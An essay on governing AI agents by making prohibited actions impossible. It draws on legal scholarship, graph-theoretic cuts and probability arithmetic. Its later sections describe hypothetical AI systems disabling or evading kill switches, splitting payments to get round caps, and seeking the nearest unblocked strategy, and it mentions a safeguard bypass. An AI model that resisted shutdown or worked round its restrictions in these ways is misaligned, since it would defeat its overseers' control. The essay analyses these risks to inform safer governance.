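# Can AI systems be governed by making prohibited actions physically impossible?

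## What it means to prohibit an action by design

Regulation by design means pursuing a regulatory goal by shaping a product, program or place, either instead of telling people what to do or in addition to it. For example, a supermarket that keeps losing trolleys can put up a sign forbidding customers to take them out of the car park, but customers can ignore it, so the supermarket has to rely on good manners or on catching someone. It can instead fit each trolley with a wheel that locks at the edge of the car park. Similarly, the people who build and govern artificial intelligence (AI) systems can train or instruct a system not to do certain things, or they can build the system and its surroundings so that it is unable to do them.

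Elmer Isaacks patented the first trolley lock in 1968, according to Willamette Week's *How Do Anti-Theft Wheel Locks on Shopping Carts Know to Trip* (2022). Today, a brake engages when the trolley rolls over a buried wire that carries electric pulses. Hackaday's *Tech in Plain Sight* (2025) points out that if only one wheel locks, a customer can lift that wheel off the ground and keep walking. A second locking wheel makes this harder. The supermarket wants to keep its trolleys, but the lock only stops people from rolling them over the wire, and a thief can still load one into a van. This gap hardly matters for trolleys, since few people want one badly enough, but it matters much more for a machine that can try one method after another until something works.

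### From rules to technological management

Gavaghan (2017) remarks in *Lex Machina* that prohibiting actions by design is as old as doors that lock. Everyday examples include speed bumps and the ticket barriers at railway stations. Some of these designs only support a rule. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for designs that go further and remove the option of non-compliance. In *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), he describes a kind of translation, in which a regulator who thinks people should not do x turns that view into a practical design instead of a written rule. The design makes x unavailable, so nobody needs to tell people that x is wrong.

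Brownsword uses the example of a shop to distinguish technology that supports a rule from technology that replaces it. A sensor that sounds an alarm when somebody carries unpaid goods through the exit supports the rule against theft, but the thief can still run. Exit doors that stay shut until the customer has paid replace the rule, at least for as long as the doors hold. He also counts it as technological management to remove the person who might break the rule, for instance by automating driving. Automation removes the driver who might speed, but somebody then has to decide what the machine that replaces the driver will be able to do.

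Regulatory design often does not try to make an action impossible. In an early framework for the field, *Towards an Understanding of Regulation by Design* (2008), Karen Yeung distinguishes designs that encourage people to change their behaviour, designs that reduce the harm the behaviour does, and designs that prevent the harmful behaviour. Pagallo (2012), in *Cracking down on autonomy*, uses the same three aims and gives digital examples. On file-sharing networks, a reputation score encourages users who only download to share files too. A hospital database that stores patients' names apart from their medical details reduces the harm if the wrong person gets in. Digital rights management, the software locks that publishers put on songs and films, is meant to prevent unauthorised copying altogether.

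A supermarket could protect its trolleys in three ways. A coin deposit encourages customers to return them, though Hackaday doubts that a quarter deters anyone who really wants a $200 trolley. A tracking tag would let the shop recover trolleys it has lost. A wheel lock is preventive, as is every physical prohibition, meaning a design that leaves a system unable to perform an action because of its hardware, its location or the laws of nature. A design counts as preventive if it aims to prevent an action, even if it fails. Digital rights management is therefore preventive even where people copy the songs anyway.

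Preventive design takes up a large share of the academic literature. *Regulation by Design* (Prifti, Morley and colleagues, 2024) reviews 174 articles on regulation by design in digital technologies and sorts them by method. It uses "hardcoding" to mean building in rigid rules that ignore context, whose main strength is that they take effect almost automatically. "Softcoding" means building in rules that respond to context and leave the user some choice, such as a consent screen. The review found 41 papers on hardcoding, 28 on softcoding, 32 on a combination of the two, and 22 on criteria for assessing the risks of a design. It illustrates the drawback of rigid rules with the speed bump, which slows emergency vehicles as well as reckless drivers.

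These figures show what scholars write about, not how well hardcoding works. The search phrase "by design" probably also tilted the sample towards privacy, the regulatory goal in 89 of the papers. In 64 papers the immediate target of the design is the technology itself, as it would be when restricting an AI system. The techniques that Prifti and colleagues list as hardcoding (anonymisation, pseudonymisation, data obfuscation, encryption) are all carried out by software. In this literature, a "hard" rule is one that makes no exceptions, whether or not anything physical enforces it.

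### Three strengths of restriction on an AI agent

The choice matters most for AI agents. An agent here is a model with access to tools, usually a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The model requests an action, such as searching the web, running code or moving a robot's arm. A surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model makes its next request. This repeats until the agent reaches its goal or somebody stops it. Agents are appealing because nobody has to specify the steps in advance, but this also makes it hard to list every step an agent must not take.

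Suppose a company sets an agent to work on its customer records and wants to be sure the records never reach outsiders. It could run the agent on a computer with no network hardware, in a locked room. Sending an email from that computer would then be physically impossible. This physical prohibition lasts only while the hardware and location stay as they are, so an employee could end it by plugging in a network adapter.

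The company may find this too inconvenient and leave the network in place. It can then use other programs to block outgoing messages, deny the agent's account permission to open certain files, or confine the agent to an isolated environment with access to only a few approved services. This is external software enforcement, in which programs outside the AI model block prohibited actions. It works only if those programs have no errors that the agent could exploit, are configured correctly, and recognise a prohibited action when the agent attempts it.

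The company can instead instruct the agent not to disclose customer records, and choose a model whose developer has trained it to refuse such requests. The agent can still send the records, so protection depends entirely on the model being disposed to withhold them, including in situations its trainers did not foresee.

How firmly a restriction holds is separate from how much it covers. An agent on a computer without network hardware cannot send an email, whatever it tries. But customer records may still get out if the agent copies them into a report that an employee later posts online. An instruction to let no customer record reach anyone outside the company is much weaker, since the agent can disregard it, but it prohibits the leak by any route, which no network hardware can be designed to do.

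### What "impossible" usually means for software

Much of what people call impossible for a software agent is actually prevented by external software enforcement, because the hardware is general-purpose. A disk that can save a file can also erase one, and a network card that can carry a permitted message can also carry a forbidden one, since the two differ only in content and the card doesn't filter by content. To make the forbidden message physically impossible, the company would have to give up the permitted one too, and with it most of the agent's usefulness. So it keeps the hardware and adds a program that sorts permitted messages from forbidden ones.

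According to Gavaghan, Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar of the internet, contrasts the physical world, which is constrained by physical laws, with the online world, which is controlled by code that people write. Lessig took this to mean that control online could become almost total. An online game can build its rules into the terrain so that a player cannot walk through a wall, although Gavaghan notes the exception of hacks and cheat codes. This control is also fragile, because people can write code badly and can rewrite it.

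He also recounts how Amazon remotely deleted several e-books from its customers' Kindles in July 2009 because of a dispute about publication rights. A bookseller could not have done this with paper books. The episode is usually cited as a warning about the power of vendors, but it also bears on how long a software restriction lasts. If a company can remotely change what a device is able to do, it can also remove a block it has installed, deliberately or by mistake.

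Software enforcement also has to detect what it is meant to stop. New Zealand's government runs a filter, which internet providers can adopt, against websites that contain child sexual abuse material. According to Gavaghan, the filter compares each address a user requests with a list that officials have compiled, and shows a notice instead of the page if the address is listed. Because the filter blocks only listed addresses, a site with the same kind of material that officials have not yet found remains open to anyone who knows where it is.

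The same distinction applies to machines that move, though it is harder to see. A robot arm that is too short to reach a door cannot open it. A longer arm whose controller rejects any command to move past a set line looks just as safe to an observer, but it can open the door if the controller fails or somebody moves the line. *Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue* (Kerr, 2010) mentions a golf cart that stops working when somebody drives it towards the green. The cart is physically able to reach the green, but a digital lock prevents it. Even the supermarket trolley is a mixed case, because its brake is physical but locks only when it receives a signal. The reader whose question Willamette Week answered had complained of wheels that locked close to the shop or inside it.

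### Means, ends and routes

Scholars of regulation have long distinguished actions from results. In *Rule Design* (2024), Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, defines means-based rules as those that require firms to take or avoid particular actions, and ends-based rules as those that require firms to achieve or avoid particular results. He also distinguishes "micro" rules, which concern one contributor or causal pathway to a problem, from "macro" rules, which concern the ultimate problem itself. A limit on a factory's emissions is a micro rule about ends because it caps one output and lets the factory choose how to stay under the cap. A food hygiene law that makes each producer analyse its own hazards and plan against them is a macro rule about means. Liability for harm is a macro rule about ends because it penalises the accident without prescribing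 how to avoid it.

An action restriction, meaning any measure that removes or limits particular actions, belongs in the scheme's remaining category, with the prescriptive rules that Coglianese calls micro-means. It addresses one pathway by ruling out a step in it. The company stops the agent from opening network connections only because it wants the records to stay inside, so the restriction is a rule about means that serves an end.

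According to Coglianese, prescriptive rules suit problems that are stable, well understood and similar across firms. Compliance is also comparatively easy to check. An inspector can quickly confirm that a computer has no network card, but has no comparable way to confirm that no record will leak. However, the prescribed means may fail to control the risk at some firms that adopt it. An AI agent that works out its own steps does not clearly pose a stable, well-understood problem.

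The law can prohibit an end directly by making a company liable for what its agent does, but the penalty comes after the harm, and Coglianese observes that such rules typically serve as a backstop to others. Designers face a more basic difficulty, because a barrier has to act on something definite, such as a wheel, a cable or an address on a list. Pagallo held that no one could program software to prevent even a wrong as simple as defamation. Whether a sentence is defamatory depends on whether it is true and on who reads it, and neither can be detected in the act of typing.

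Pagallo was writing in 2012, and language models now judge the meaning of a sentence far better than any filter of that time. His point is weaker now but still applies, because a program that judges content produces an estimate, and a block that relies on the estimate fails whenever the estimate is wrong. Prifti and colleagues give one example of a hardcoded requirement in which a platform bars illegal uploads and uses machine learning to detect them, so even a rigid rule is only as reliable as the detector.

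A prohibited outcome is a state of the world that the governor wants to prevent, however it comes about, and a route is any sequence of actions that leads to it. For example, courts in New Zealand can order some drink-drivers to use an alcohol interlock, a breath-testing device that Gavaghan describes in detail. The prohibited outcome here is a drunk person driving on the road. One route is to drink and then start the engine, and the device blocks it by keeping the engine off when the breath reading is too high. Another is to start the engine sober and drink on the way, which is presumably one reason the driver must give further samples at random times during the trip. A third is to borrow a car that has no interlock, and no device in the driver's own car can prevent that.

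Whether anyone can govern AI systems by making prohibited actions impossible depends on how those actions relate to the outcome. Removing an action is enough if the action itself is the danger and the restriction holds. If the danger is an outcome, the governor has to make at least one step of every route to it impossible, and needs some reason to believe that no route has been missed. The question is under what conditions a governor can do this when the agent finds its own routes.

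## Whether making conduct impossible counts as governing it

### Law reaches machines through people

If a company's AI agent leaks customer records, a court can fine the company and order it to prevent another leak. Fining the agent would be pointless because it owns nothing, and it has no reason to fear prison. Gervais (2021), in *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI*, bases his account of AI regulation on this difference. He argues that law works by influencing human minds. It can take people's assets or imprison them, but it cannot make a crow fly west instead of east. Fines work on corporations because people make a corporation's decisions and react to the fine. When an AI system chooses its own actions, the law can influence that choice only through the people who build, own or use the system.

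An injunction against the system itself would therefore achieve nothing unless the people responsible were willing and able to obey it, because somebody would have to turn the court's order into code. Gervais uses John Danaher's term "retribution gap" for the underlying problem, which is that machines increasingly cause harm but are not suitable targets for the blame and punishment that give law much of its power over people.

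A developer can still train a model to follow statutes. Some of what Gervais wrote about the difficulty of teaching law to machines is out of date, because language models have become much better at reading legal text since 2021. But such a model follows the law because its developer trained it to, and the legal penalty for a breach still falls on people.

Design is attractive because it works on people whether or not they know the rule, and on machines too. A locked door stops a robot as well as it stops a person. Design also helps where liability may fail. When someone uses a machine to do harm, or programs it badly, that person is the obvious defendant. But Gervais thinks that when someone sets a harmless goal and the machine picks a destructive way to reach it, the link between the person's conduct and the harm may be too weak for a court to hold anybody liable. Victims may then get no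 compensation, which makes it more important to prevent the harm.

The device he discusses most is the kill switch, hardware or software that interrupts a machine's operation temporarily or permanently. He would require one in every AI system but considers it far from sufficient. Being switched off would stop a system from reaching its goal, so a capable system may try to disable the switch. It may also have copies running on other computers, or learn to manipulate the people who are supposed to use the switch. Even a switch that works perfectly cannot undo harm already done.

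Gervais would also require programmers to build in ethical rules, and would have the law ban or severely limit uses whose risks clearly outweigh their benefits. An insurance scheme would pay victims when nobody is liable. Even the bans would work by penalizing the people who design, market or use the systems. He also wants the kill switch's code to prevent the machine from detecting or deactivating it. This requirement specifies a result, and engineers would have to find out whether they can achieve it.

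### Reasons and moral choice

Shortly before Christmas 2018, London Gatwick airport closed for two days after an unauthorised drone was sighted. Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, contrasts two responses. The government promised the police new powers and widened the no-fly zone for drones around airports. Other people wanted a technology that would make it impossible in practice to fly a drone there. The no-fly zone is a rule about what drone owners ought to do. A drone that cannot enter the zone only limits what its owner can do, so Brownsword calls designs like this "non-normative".

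The objection to treating physical prevention as governance is that rules give people reasons to act. Someone who knows a rule can agree with it, criticise it, or break it and face the consequences. A design that removes the choice makes these responses irrelevant, so it may control people's conduct without governing them the way law does.

In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), the American law professor Michael Rich considers the case where this objection seems weakest. One of his examples is a car with a built-in alcohol sensor that stops drunk people from driving it. Nobody has a right to drive drunk, and punishment comes too late for the people a drunk driver kills. But a driver who cannot drive drunk no longer obeys the law by choice, and a faulty sensor would strand sober drivers.

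The part of the objection about moral choice is much weaker when the thing restrained is an AI system. Removing the network card from the agent's computer takes away no opportunity to be honest that the law has ever protected. If Gervais is right that legal rules never guided the machine directly, the design takes no legal guidance away from it either. The worry about faulty sensors remains, because it concerns the people who depend on the device.

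Brownsword's distinction also matters in practice for designers, because an agent can't tell from a closed network why the company closed it. If the agent's task still seems to require sending the record, it may look for another way to send it. An instruction not to send the record covers those other ways too, if the model follows it, so a designer has good reason to both close the network and give the instruction.

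### Whose agency a restriction reduces

In *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, Lucy (2024) objects that replacing law with design would reduce people's agency. By agency he means being aware of the world, engaging with it deliberately, and having some control over how one acts in it. He imagines a country that replaces most of its private law with technology. Contracts execute automatically, electronic boundaries keep people off each other's property, and self-driving vehicles never crash. People there no longer decide whether to keep a contract or how carefully to drive, so if nothing else changes, they have fewer occasions to exercise agency.

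This assumes that agency comes in amounts. Lucy defends the assumption with a measure of freedom that the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter developed. Take a list of actions, of which a person is free to perform F, while other people prevent her from performing U. Her freedom is then

F / (F + U).

Lucy adapts an example of Carter's with three actions: walking down a street, going into a neighbour's premises to drink her orange juice, and walking away. Someone who can do all three scores 3/3. An electronic boundary that keeps them out of the neighbour's premises lowers the score to 2/3. The result depends on how one divides conduct into actions, and Lucy counts kinds of action rather than every instance. He admits that counting them for a real society would be very complicated.

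One reply to Lucy is that agency would move from people to machines rather than disappear. He accepts that AI systems can have agency in his sense, since they observe their surroundings and act on what they observe. But he classes them as tools, valuable only for their usefulness to people, so giving them more agency does not make up for what people lose.

The same reasoning supports restrictions on AI systems. If a machine's agency matters only because of what it does for people, taking away one of its actions is a loss only if people lose something. Lucy suggests that humans, and possibly many animals, matter in their own right because of some capacity, such as setting their own ends. Anyone who came to believe that an AI system had this capacity would have to reconsider the argument. Lucy also anticipates the objection that design mostly removes opportunities to break the law, which nobody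 should miss. To answer it, one has to hold that human agency is valuable even when people use it badly, a claim nobody needs to make about a tool.

Restrictions on a tool also restrict the people who use it. Suppose a customer asks the company for a copy of her own record, as European data protection law entitles her to do. The agent cannot send it because its computer has no network card, and neither can an employee who does all his work through the agent. The restriction was meant to prevent leaks, but it also blocks a disclosure that the law requires. This does little harm if the employee can print the record and mail it. The harm grows as people do more of their work through agents and keep fewer other ways of doing it.

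### Errors and the chance to contest them

Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who works on law and computing, objects that design leaves no room for interpretation. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) explains that she traces this difference between design and law to modern law's reliance on written text. People have to interpret a text, so they can disagree about its meaning and ask a court to decide. Code takes effect without that process. A driver charged with speeding can tell a court that she was taking an injured child to hospital. If her car cannot exceed the limit, she is never charged, so she has no hearing at which to explain why she needed to speed.

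An AI agent does not go to court, so it loses nothing here, but the people who depend on it can lose a great deal. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an example. The AI company Anthropic had released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The public got Claude Fable 5, in which classifiers (programs that sort requests by content) diverted questions touching on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. In June 2026, three days after the public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both versions from everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

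The government's justification was that someone had demonstrated a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable capabilities. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Access returned in stages, and Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, after training a classifier to block the bypass.

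Anthropic could dispute the order in public, but ordinary users who had lost access had no obvious place to object. The classifiers raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A biologist may get a worse answer because a classifier has diverted her legitimate question, and she can complain about the error only if she knows the question was diverted.

Hildebrandt's own remedy is to build into the technology a way to challenge it. The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial model. Ződi and Bódig note that it requires online platforms to run a complaints procedure and give reasons for their decisions. A company that restricts an AI agent could likewise tell users when a block has taken effect and why, and let a named employee grant an exception.

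A procedure for lifting a block makes the restriction fairer but also weaker, because the procedure is itself a possible route to the prohibited outcome. If an employee can approve the release of a record to the customer it concerns, someone may use a false request to get it released to the wrong person. Requiring the employee to walk to another computer and check the customer's identity would make this harder, but it would also slow down every legitimate request. The company has to decide how much delay to accept for the added protection, because the design doesn't determine that.

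### Who decides what the barrier forbids

Marco Almada objects in *Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures* (2023) that requirements of this kind in European Union law hand legal decisions to designers. When a statute requires developers to build data protection into their software, somebody at the developer has to decide what data protection means for that product, and users then have to accept that decision.

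This objection applies fully to AI systems. The company wants no customer record to reach an outsider, but the programmer who writes the block has to define "outsider". The word might include the customer, the company's auditor, or a subcontractor who needs the record to do his job. The programmer's definition becomes the rule, even if no lawyer or manager looks at it.

Ződi and Bódig accept that design transfers power to designers, but deny that this takes design outside the law. They use Brownsword's example of golf carts, which resembles Kerr's. A golf club used to penalise players who drove off the permitted path, and later bought carts that satellite positioning keeps on the path. The club's arrangement used to guide the players and now guides the people who configure the carts, whom the law can hold to standards like anyone else. Ződi and Bódig therefore think it is misleading to call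 a design non-normative without qualification, since it may remove choice for one group while imposing duties on another.

Their reply is stronger for AI than for golf. The carts take away a rule that used to guide the players, but restraining an AI system takes no such rule away, because the law addressed only people to begin with. A statute requiring AI developers to fit a physical restraint would impose an ordinary legal duty on them, which a court could enforce in the usual way.

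Ződi and Bódig also doubt that code will replace law. Modern states already impose many detailed technical duties, such as fitting a building with a fire alarm that meets a certain specification. Regulation by code continues this practice and depends on legal institutions to support and limit it. They call the prediction that technology will completely take over regulation "premature at best".

They are less reassuring about who will be in control. Governments that lack money and technical expertise find automatic enforcement hard to resist. Regulators increasingly negotiate rules with a handful of powerful companies and let those companies fill in important details. The Digital Services Act, for example, requires platforms to have a complaints procedure but leaves them to work out how far freedom of expression extends under their own rules. An AI developer that writes both the restriction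 and the standard for judging it would have similar power.

It may also become hard to tell who is responsible. One company may train the model, another may rent out the computers it runs on, and a third may set its permissions. If a record leaks, each can blame the others. Ződi and Bódig say that the basic idea of regulation breaks down only when nobody bears responsibility for what the technology does to people. Lucy has suggested that automation may eventually leave even the designers without a role, but Ződi and Bódig dismiss this as hypothetical. It would become less hypothetical if companies had AI systems write the restrictions on other AI systems and nobody reviewed the result.

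### What an order to stop can achieve

Making a named person responsible does not guarantee that the person can do what the law requires. Perez argues that technical feasibility limits what regulation can achieve. For example, no rule can shorten the time a train physically needs to brake. Regulators can instead limit the train's speed and require a safe distance between trains, so that each train can stop in time. Some machines are dangerous to stop suddenly. Abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the release that the operators want to prevent, so they have to shut it down in sequence.

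AI agents add two difficulties. An agent may be active on several services, so it can continue on one after somebody stops it on another. Unlike a train, it may also resist being stopped. Where safeguards inside the model cannot guarantee that it will accept being stopped, Perez wants regulators to rely on limits that apply earlier and from outside, including permissions that constrain what the system can do and external controls that do not need its cooperation. In effect, this is a legal argument for restricting an agent's actions in advance, since an order to stop it may arrive too late or fail.

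Technical means are not enough either. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Other passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Perez concludes that, besides a stop button, a working arrangement needs somebody with the authority to use it and laws that specify what evidence justifies a stop and whose judgement counts.

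He looks for these elements in about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis. In cases where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element for harms such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores was mostly the legal authority to intervene. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly the technical capacity.

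These figures are rough. The database contains only reported incidents, so 80% is not a rate for AI systems in general. Two language models coded the incidents under a protocol fixed in advance, and judging what could have stopped an incident always involves some guesswork. The finding about agents still gives some support to physical restraints, because technical capacity is what a restraint can supply. The laws provide little of what else is needed. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements to make systems stoppable in only seven. None of them fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may resume.

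Together, the legal arguments make it easier to justify physically restraining an AI system than a person, provided some institution chooses the restraint, checks it and answers for it. In the company's case, a manager has to decide that the agent's computer will have no network card, knowing what useful work this rules out. Somebody has to inspect the computer periodically to make sure nobody has added one. Customers and employees need a person who can hear their complaints and correct a mistaken block, and the company has to accept liability if a record leaks anyway.

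## When blocking actions blocks an outcome

A manager responsible for a restriction on an AI agent needs a way to tell whether it will work. Suppose a firm lets an agent buy its supplies, and the agent must never cause the firm to lose more than £10,000 in a day. A bank can refuse a transfer and an ordering system can reject an order, but no device can block a loss directly. The firm therefore has to choose which actions to block, such as transfers or orders, and show that the loss cannot happen without them.

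### Routes and cuts

One can draw this problem as a graph, a set of points with arrows between them. Each point stands for a situation, such as the agent having placed an order. Each arrow stands for an action, by the agent or somebody else, that turns one situation into another. One point is the start of the day and another is the prohibited outcome. A route is a path along the arrows from the start to the outcome, and blocking an action removes its arrow.

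Removing a set of arrows prevents the outcome if and only if the set is a cut, meaning that it contains at least one arrow from every route. If the set misses a route, the agent can still follow that route, however many other actions the firm has blocked. If the set is a cut, every route is missing a step, so the agent can't complete any of them, regardless of its intelligence, as long as the cut holds.

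The firm also wants its supplies, so it needs a cut that still leaves the agent some way to fill the warehouse. Removing every arrow that leaves the start would always produce a cut, but that amounts to switching the agent off.

A theorem that the mathematician Karl Menger published in 1927 gives the size of the smallest cut. The minimum number of arrows the firm must remove equals the largest number of routes of which no two share an arrow. If there are five such routes, removing one arrow breaks at most one of them, so the firm must remove at least five arrows. If five is the largest such number, removing some set of five arrows is always enough, though this is harder to prove.

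The proof in TU Delft's *Algoritmiek Disjoint Paths* treats each arrow as a pipe that can carry one unit of flow. The maximum flow from the start to the outcome then equals the largest number of routes that share no arrow with each other. At maximum flow, some boundary separates the start from the outcome such that every arrow crossing it towards the outcome is full. Every route has to cross this boundary, so those arrows are a cut, and their number equals the maximum flow.

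When the number is small, the steps in the cut are a chokepoint, because every route must pass through at least one of them. The firm can also use the theorem to reject an inadequate set of blocks without testing it. If someone can name five routes that share no steps, four blocks cannot be enough. But the theorem applies only to the graph as drawn, and an arrow the firm has left out could raise the number of blocks needed but never lower it.

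### Five ways to lose £10,000

The purchasing agent could cause the loss in at least five ways. The table shows how two plausible restrictions affect them. One is a £5,000 cap on each transfer the agent orders, and the other is a £10,000 daily cap on all money leaving the firm's bank account.

| Route | Cap on each transfer | Daily cap on the account |
|---|---|---|
| One transfer of £15,000 to a fraudulent seller | Closed | Closed |
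| Eight transfers of £2,000 to the same seller | Open | Closed |
| New bank details on a real supplier's record, so that the firm's next £12,000 payment goes to a stranger | Open | Closed |
| A message asking an employee to pay a false £12,000 invoice | Open | Closed |
| £20,000 of useless goods, ordered on credit | Open | Open |

The cap on each transfer closes only the route that its designer probably had in mind. It does not limit the number of transfers or apply to payments made by the firm's accounting system or an employee. The daily cap does much better because four of the routes end at the same chokepoint, where the bank pays out the money. The credit route avoids this chokepoint because the firm owes the supplier as soon as it places the order, and no money has to leave the account that day. The credit route shares no arrow with the other four, so by Menger's theorem the firm needs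 at least two blocks.

The daily cap also stops the firm from paying its staff if wages come to £60,000 a month and leave from the same account. A chokepoint such as the bank's payment step blocks many harmful routes because so many payments pass through it, and it often blocks harmless ones for the same reason. The firm could exempt payroll from the cap, but then an agent with access to the payroll records could cause a loss by altering them. The firm could instead give the agent a separate account and cap only that. Payroll would then go through, but so would a misdirected supplier payment or an employee's payment of a false invoice, because these also come from the main account.

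Suppose the firm keeps the daily cap and adds a £10,000 daily limit on credit. The agent could still waste £6,000 from the account and £6,000 on credit, losing the firm £12,000 without breaching either limit. To prevent this, each point in the graph has to record the day's running total across both, and something has to enforce a limit on that total.

If thirty suppliers sell to the firm on credit, the agent has thirty separate ways to run up a debt. The firm can reduce these to one by getting every supplier to accept only orders that come through the firm's purchasing system. This chokepoint lasts only as long as all thirty suppliers keep to the arrangement and no new supplier offers credit without knowing about it.

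### How small gaps add up

So far each block has either worked or not. In practice, external software enforcement works most of the time. Suppose that each of n separate routes has one block, that each block holds with probability 0.99, and that the blocks fail independently of one another. Then

probability that all n blocks hold = 0.99ⁿ.

If each block independently holds with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them hold is 0.90 for 10 routes and 0.37 for 100. A firm with 100 routes guarded this well will probably have at least one open. To raise the probability that all 100 hold to 0.99, each block could fail only once in 10,000 times instead of once in 100. A loss also requires the agent to take an open route, so these figures are not probabilities of a loss.

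Failures are often not independent, because blocks tend to run on the same program or depend on the same administrator. If all 100 blocks are rules in one program and fail only when the program fails, the probability that all of them hold is 0.99, the same as for a single block, but a failure opens 100 routes at once. The probability is lower than under independence if no two blocks ever fail at the same time, because 100 blocks that each fail one per cent of the time would then leave exactly one route open at any moment.

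Shared failures do the most damage when the firm has put several barriers on one route. Two independent barriers that each hold with probability 0.99 will both fail only once in 10,000 times, which is the reliability each route needs when there are 100 of them. But if both barriers depend on the same password, anyone who steals it gets past both, and the second adds almost no protection. The firm gains more from adding a second barrier that a different person runs on a different system than from making the existing one stricter.

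### Routes nobody has found

All this arithmetic covers routes that the firm knows about. To look for others, the firm might pay testers to attack a copy of its systems and record every success. Suppose they report 40 successes. Many of these repeat a route that another tester had already found, but 12 of the routes turn up exactly once. A formula that takes its name from the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates how much the testers have missed:

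probability that the next success uses a new route ≈ routes found exactly once / all successes = 12/40 = 0.30.

This works because a report picked at random from the 40 has a 12 in 40 chance of describing a route that appears in none of the other 39. In that case, someone who had read only the other 39 would find a new route in the 40th. If many routes have turned up only once, new ones are evidently still turning up, and the firm should not treat its list as complete.

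The estimate does not give the number of missing routes. A probability of 0.30 could come from a few routes that the testers happened to overlook or from hundreds that are each very hard to find. The estimate also assumes that the next success comes from the same kind of search as the first 40, but a more capable agent would search differently. The reports show what people with the testers' skills tend to find in the time they had. An agent that reads the firm's entire software in an hour may start with a route that the testers would have found once in a million attempts, and their reports contain no evidence about such a route.

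The firm would get an estimate of zero missed routes if the testers had found every route on the list at least twice, but even that would be reassuring only about searchers who resemble the testers. A high estimate is more informative, because a list that is incomplete for ordinary testers is unlikely to be complete for anyone better. Closing the listed routes also makes the estimate less reliable, because an agent that finds the usual routes shut will spend its effort on unusual ones.

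### The loophole principle and the nearest unblocked strategy

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell expects a capable enough AI system to find a way around a prohibition. He discusses a robot that might disable its own off-switch so that it can finish fetching the coffee. The logician Moshe Vardi suggested changing the robot's goal to fetching the coffee without disabling the switch. Russell replies that the robot could obey by surrounding the switch with a moat full of piranhas, or by zapping anyone who came near it. People want to be able to switch the robot off, and the prohibition blocks only one of the ways it could stop them.

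From this he concludes that when a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to produce some result, people will generally be unable to write prohibitions that stop it from producing that result or an equivalent one. He calls this the loophole principle, and compares the task to writing tax law without loopholes, which legislators have failed to do for thousands of years. *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* extends the comparison from written rules to "provably enforceable restrictions on behavior". He also doubts that a firewall could contain such a machine, since nobody has yet built one that is secure against ordinary people.

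The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the phrase "nearest unblocked strategy" for the plan an AI system is likely to try next when its preferred plan is blocked. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a reference website about AI alignment, describes a hypothetical AI system whose goal is human happiness. It behaves well until it becomes capable enough to think of giving people heroin. When the programmers notice and penalise that plan, the system switches to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it considers developing a new one. They penalise the system for forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay people to do it, and then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily.

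The replacement resembles the original because the goal has not changed. The features that made heroin score highly still score highly, so the best remaining plan tends to keep most of them and change just enough to avoid the penalty. On this reasoning, a purchasing agent that has to pay £15,000 and meets a £5,000 cap would try several payments of £4,999 before anything more unusual. Each patch in the story also appears to work until the system becomes more capable and can carry out more plans, so good behaviour after a patch is weak evidence that the patch was a cut.

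The story is about penalties in a system's goal. A penalty leaves the system able to take the penalized action, whereas a physical prohibition makes the action impossible. Either way, an agent that picks the best available plan will drop a plan that carries a large penalty or that it cannot carry out, and move to the next best one.

### What the argument needs

An agent can get round a restriction in this way only if it has something to gain, a route is open, and it can find that route. These conditions are separate, and a governor can try to remove any of them.

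A purchasing agent has no obvious reason to want its firm poorer. *Just make a new rule*, a forum post on rules in human society, points out that people look for nearest unblocked strategies mainly when they oppose what a rule is meant to achieve. Most drivers have little reason to search for gaps in the traffic laws because they want safe roads, whereas people put a lot of ingenuity into getting round income tax, since few of them want to have less money.

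However, the agent can have a reason to evade a restriction without wanting the outcome the restriction is meant to prevent. Suppose its task is to keep the warehouse stocked, a pump costs £8,000, and each transfer is capped at £5,000. The agent can complete the task by splitting the price into two payments. It does not want to lose money, but it has learned to get round the cap, and it will do the same when the seller is a fraud. The agent needs only an incentive to take the blocked action, which can arise much more easily than an incentive to cause harm.

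Russell thinks that designers should work on the incentive, and that the way to do it is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. He gives the example of a robot that can book a hotel for its owner. As far as the robot knows, the booking is worth anything between −40 and +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth +10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot instead explains its plan and lets her switch it off, she will do so in the 40 per cent of cases where the booking is bad for her, and the remaining cases are worth +30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth

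0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = +18,

so the robot prefers to leave the switch alone. By contrast, as he argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective can be expected to defend itself against any interference.

A purchasing agent with this kind of uncertainty might take the transfer cap as evidence of what the firm wants, and ask before splitting a payment. Russell describes two limits to this result. The robot defers less to an owner who makes mistakes. And if it has ruled out her true preferences from the start, it can become certain of something false and no longer have a reason to wait for her. The calculation also describes an idealised decision-maker, and a firm that buys an agent has no easy way to check that the agent reasons like this.

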